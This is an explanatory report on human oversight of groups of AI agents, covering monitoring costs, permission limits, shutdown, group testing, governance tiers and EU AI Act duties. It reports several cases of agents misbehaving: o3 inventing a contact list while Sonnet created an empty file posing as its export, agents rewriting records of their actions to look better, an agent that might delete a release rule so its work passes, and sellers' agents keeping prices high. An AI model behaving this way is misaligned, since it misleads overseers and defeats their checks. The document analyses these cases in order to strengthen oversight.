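If 1% of messages show agents cheating, a random sample of 300 has a 95% chance of including at least one of them, and reading the sample takes 50 minutes. But if only 27 of the 2.7 million messages matter, a sample of that size has a 0.3% chance of including one. Raising that chance to 95% would require reading nearly 300,000 messages, which would take about 800 hours. These percentages are the chances of catching a problem only if reviewers recognise every problem they read. Reid and colleagues recommend testing this by inserting known errors and counting how many reviewers catch at their normal workload.

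Automatic checks can cover every message. Suppose a checking program catches 90% of the 27 important messages and wrongly flags one in a thousand of the others. It would flag about 24 important messages and 2,700 harmless ones. Reviewing these at five minutes each would take about 230 hours, so three people could do it during the run instead of 85. But if the checker is itself a language model, it may miss the same errors as the agents. Reid and colleagues cite a study of over 350 models in which, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same answer about 60% of the time, although hard questions may explain part of this.

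People can also limit their review to actions that can't be undone. Anthropic estimated that only 0.8% of the actions in its sample were irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. At that rate, a group of agents that takes 5,000 actions would need human approval for 40. The share would be much higher for agents that make payments. Reversible actions can also cause lasting problems if nobody notices them, such as when an agent weakens a test that later work depends on.

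Limiting permissions leaves reviewers with less to catch, so Reid and colleagues recommend giving each new subagent only the permissions its task requires. The subagents that translate billing files, for example, need to edit them but not release them. A subagent could still ask an agent with release permission to release refunds.py, and that agent might comply because language models tend to treat the requests they receive as authorised. Security engineers call this the confused deputy problem. To address it, Reid and colleagues recommend checking authority again at each sensitive action, so the releasing agent would need proof of a security review rather than another agent's request.

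A person also needs to be able to stop the whole run. Shutting down an orchestrator may leave its subagents running unsupervised, so the shutdown signal has to reach them too. Time limits and a cap on the number of subagents provide a backup if the signal fails to reach them. Stopping a run won't recover a payment already made, but restoring an earlier saved version can undo changes to files.

### Testing the group as well as its members

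Vaid's experiments on cheating showed that an agent's learned behaviour can change when it sees what other agents are doing. Reid and colleagues therefore recommend testing the whole group in the arrangement the company plans to use. The test should start with a few agents and a few permitted actions in an isolated environment, then gradually become more realistic. Testers can also introduce faults, such as a missing subagent or a corrupted result, to see whether the group contains the damage or spreads it.

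Safety test results for a group of agents may not hold after a company reorganises the group. *The New Science of Managing Agents* (Lattimer, Chong and colleagues, 2026) compared three arrangements of agents using the same model, GPT-6.1 Sol, on 23 hard mathematics problems. Independent agents solved 35%, a team of four solved 57%, and a group that worked in organised phases solved 78%. The test was small and measured performance, not safety, but if reorganising agents can more than double their success rate, it could plausibly also change how they misbehave. A company should therefore repeat its safety tests after a reorganisation.

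Testing before release also can't reveal everything that customers will do. Anthropic recommends monitoring agents after release, but in February it had no reliable way to link separate requests through its programming interface into one session. If a customer divides a harmful job into harmless-looking parts, as the hackers did in the 2025 spying campaign, a monitor that examines each request separately could approve every part.

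### Who wrote this file?

Shared knowledge helps agents work without asking people for facts, but it can make a false claim hard to remove. Reid and colleagues describe a case from the AI Village, a public experiment in which agents from several companies share files and a group chat. In mid-2025, four agents were organising an event when one of them, OpenAI's o3, invented a list of 93 contacts. When o3 asked Claude Sonnet to look up the list, Sonnet created an empty file named as if it were an export of the list. Other agents took the file as proof that the list existed.

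The four agents each spent more than eight hours over four days searching for the list, even though people repeatedly told them it didn't exist. Using models from different companies didn't prevent the mistake. A record of who created the file, and from what source, could have distinguished it from a real export. But that record might not have persuaded the agents, so people also need to be able to correct or remove the file, then find any notes that repeat the claim.

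Agents shouldn't be able to edit this record. Morris (2026), in *I study tribal psychology and build AI agents for my business students*, recounts that during the July 2026 incident, OpenAI's agents created identity badges after impersonators began posting messages. The agents also rewrote the account of their past actions to make themselves look better. Investigators with only that account could easily have been misled about who did what.

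Even a complete record may not point to a single agent at fault, since harm can result from many individually reasonable actions. Reid and colleagues recommend deciding in advance which person is accountable for each system, instead of relying on an investigation to find one agent to blame.

### Reading the rule that the checker applies

A person must review a business rule before a program enforces it, just as with a theorem in Lean. If the rule requires a security review before the release of any file that handles card numbers, one person can read the rule once instead of inspecting all 300 releases. That person should understand the security policy, because the program will enforce a badly written rule as consistently as a good one.

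The company must also control who can change the rule. An agent that struggles to get refunds.py released might remove the requirement, and every later release would then pass the check. It is therefore worth having a person approve rule changes, even when the agents do everything else alone. These changes should be rare enough for a person to read carefully, and a mistake in one can affect every file.

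### One owner, shared rules or none

All these measures require someone with the authority to impose them. Reid and colleagues' three tiers of governance help identify who has it. The table gives one example for each tier.

| Who governs the agents | Possible failure | Measure | Who can take it |
|---|---|---|---|
| One organisation governs them all | An agent gets another agent to release a file without permission | Check authority again at the moment of release | The organisation |
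| Several organisations accept common rules | Sellers' agents keep prices high without exchanging messages | Compare prices across all sellers and suspend those that break the rules | The marketplace operator, under rules the sellers have accepted |
| Nobody governs the whole | An agent falsely claims to represent a shop and takes a payment | Provide a common way to verify who is responsible for an agent | Governments, standards bodies or many companies together |

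In the second tier, each seller can inspect its own agent and find that it is following its instructions to make a profit. Only the operator is likely to see the pattern across all the agents. *Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies* (2026) notes that a platform can set rules for how agents interact, require them to disclose information and penalise manipulation.

A company can protect itself on the open internet by refusing to deal with agents it can't verify, but it can't create a common identity system on its own. Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025) argue in *Infrastructure for AI Agents* that changing how each agent behaves is useful but not enough. They call for shared systems outside the agents, including ways to link an agent's actions to the person or company responsible for it.

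A company can also misjudge which tier it is in. It may control every agent in its customer-service department, but if a customer sends an OpenClaw agent to ask for a refund, the company is dealing with an agent it doesn't govern and that its tests and shutdown controls won't cover.

### How much control should people keep?

Davenport (2026), in *It's the Agents, Stupid!*, would outlaw large groups of agents. Davenport believes that people can follow perhaps fewer than ten agents at once and shouldn't rely on agents to monitor each other. Larger groups have far more possible interactions. Ten agents form 45 pairs, while 1,200 agents, about the number in the July incident, form over 700,000.

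However, the number of agents is a poor measure of whether people can follow a group's work. The Navier–Stokes agents averaged 13 million tokens each, so reading the output of one would take about 650 hours. A limit of ten agents would permit some groups that nobody can follow and ban others whose results are easy to check, such as sixteen agents writing a compiler. It would also have prevented the Navier–Stokes run, even though Lean could check the proof without anyone reading the messages. A limit on what a group can do without approval would address Davenport's concern more directly.

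*When AIs Become Unruly Swarms* (Bariach and Law, 2026) argues for investing as much in the conditions and incentives that govern agents' interactions as in the safety of individual agents. It compares agents to a hundred fishing boats that receive a warning about whales. Ninety turn back and earn nothing, while ten ignore the warning and return with a catch, so more boats may ignore the next one. A rule can change this if the expected penalty exceeds the gain. If ignoring the warning earns 100 and the authorities catch one offender in five, the fine has to be more than 500.

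This depends on an authority that can impose the fine. In *Who governs the swarm?*, Baronchelli (2026) expects that a few platforms will govern their own agents tightly, but that nobody will be able to settle disputes between platforms. A buyer's agent and a seller's agent could each follow its own platform's rules and still disagree about a refund. Baronchelli would divide powers among several institutions, as markets do, and asks whether a person harmed by the agents could reach someone able to remedy the harm.

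Anthropic thinks people need to be able to intervene when it matters, and that requiring approval for every action would create friction without necessarily making agents safer. It notes that experienced Claude Code users approve fewer actions in advance but interrupt more often. This is good evidence that oversight can take different forms, but it comes from software, where people can test the result before releasing it. Anthropic acknowledges that the same approach may develop more slowly, or differently, in fields where checking the work takes as much expertise as doing it. A user overseeing several agents may also miss the right moment to intervene with one while looking at another. Anthropic also sells agents, so it has a commercial interest in avoiding strict approval rules.

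Microsoft's draft code of conduct for its own models, published in September 2026, ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task. According to THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control*, a model must accept shutdown and must fail a task rather than work around the rules. Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training. If models learned to follow it, they would be less likely to treat a restriction as an obstacle. But accepting shutdown makes an agent safer only if a person knows when to stop it, and a group of agents could cause harm even if each one obeys its instructions. Human control also leaves open which person an agent should obey when, for example, three managers want the same program in three different languages.

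### What EU law requires

The EU's AI Act defines an AI system as one "designed to operate with varying levels of autonomy". For high-risk systems, Article 14 requires providers to make effective human oversight possible while the system is in use. The oversight must suit the system's risks, level of autonomy and context. The people overseeing the system must be able to understand its limits, watch for automation bias in themselves, override its output and stop it safely. Article 26 requires organisations that use such a system to assign its oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

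Article 14 doesn't generally require a person to approve each action. It comes closest for systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other biometric data. With some exceptions, two people must confirm each match from these systems before anyone acts on it. In not generally requiring approval of each action, the law is closer to Anthropic's position than to a rule of constant approval.

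These oversight duties will apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses listed in Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as machinery or medical devices, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* timeline, updated in October 2026. Mills (2026) reports in *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027* that a 2026 amendment delayed the first date by 16 months but did not change the oversight duties for Annex III uses. The amendment did not delay the duty to tell people when they are interacting with AI, which has applied since 2 August 2026.

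The delay happened partly because the technical standards were late. Europe's standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and had published only one of the standards for high-risk systems by October 2026. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the amendment mainly provided more time and left the Act's excessive demands on high-risk systems in place.

The Act's high-risk duties depend on what a system does, not how many agents it has. The European Commission's *AI Act* overview lists sorting CVs and scoring people for credit among the high-risk uses. Two agents that sort job applications would therefore normally face stricter duties than 10,000 agents working on a mathematical proof. The Act's separate rules for general-purpose models, which have applied since August 2025, depend on what the model can do, not how many copies work together.

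Neither the Act's definition of an AI system nor Article 14 mentions groups of agents. If one company supplies a group as a single product for a high-risk use, the group probably counts as one system, and the people overseeing it would need to be able to stop all of it. Oversight duties are less clear when agents from different companies interact. Each provider could meet the duty for its own agent, but Article 14 doesn't explicitly require anyone to oversee what the agents do together.
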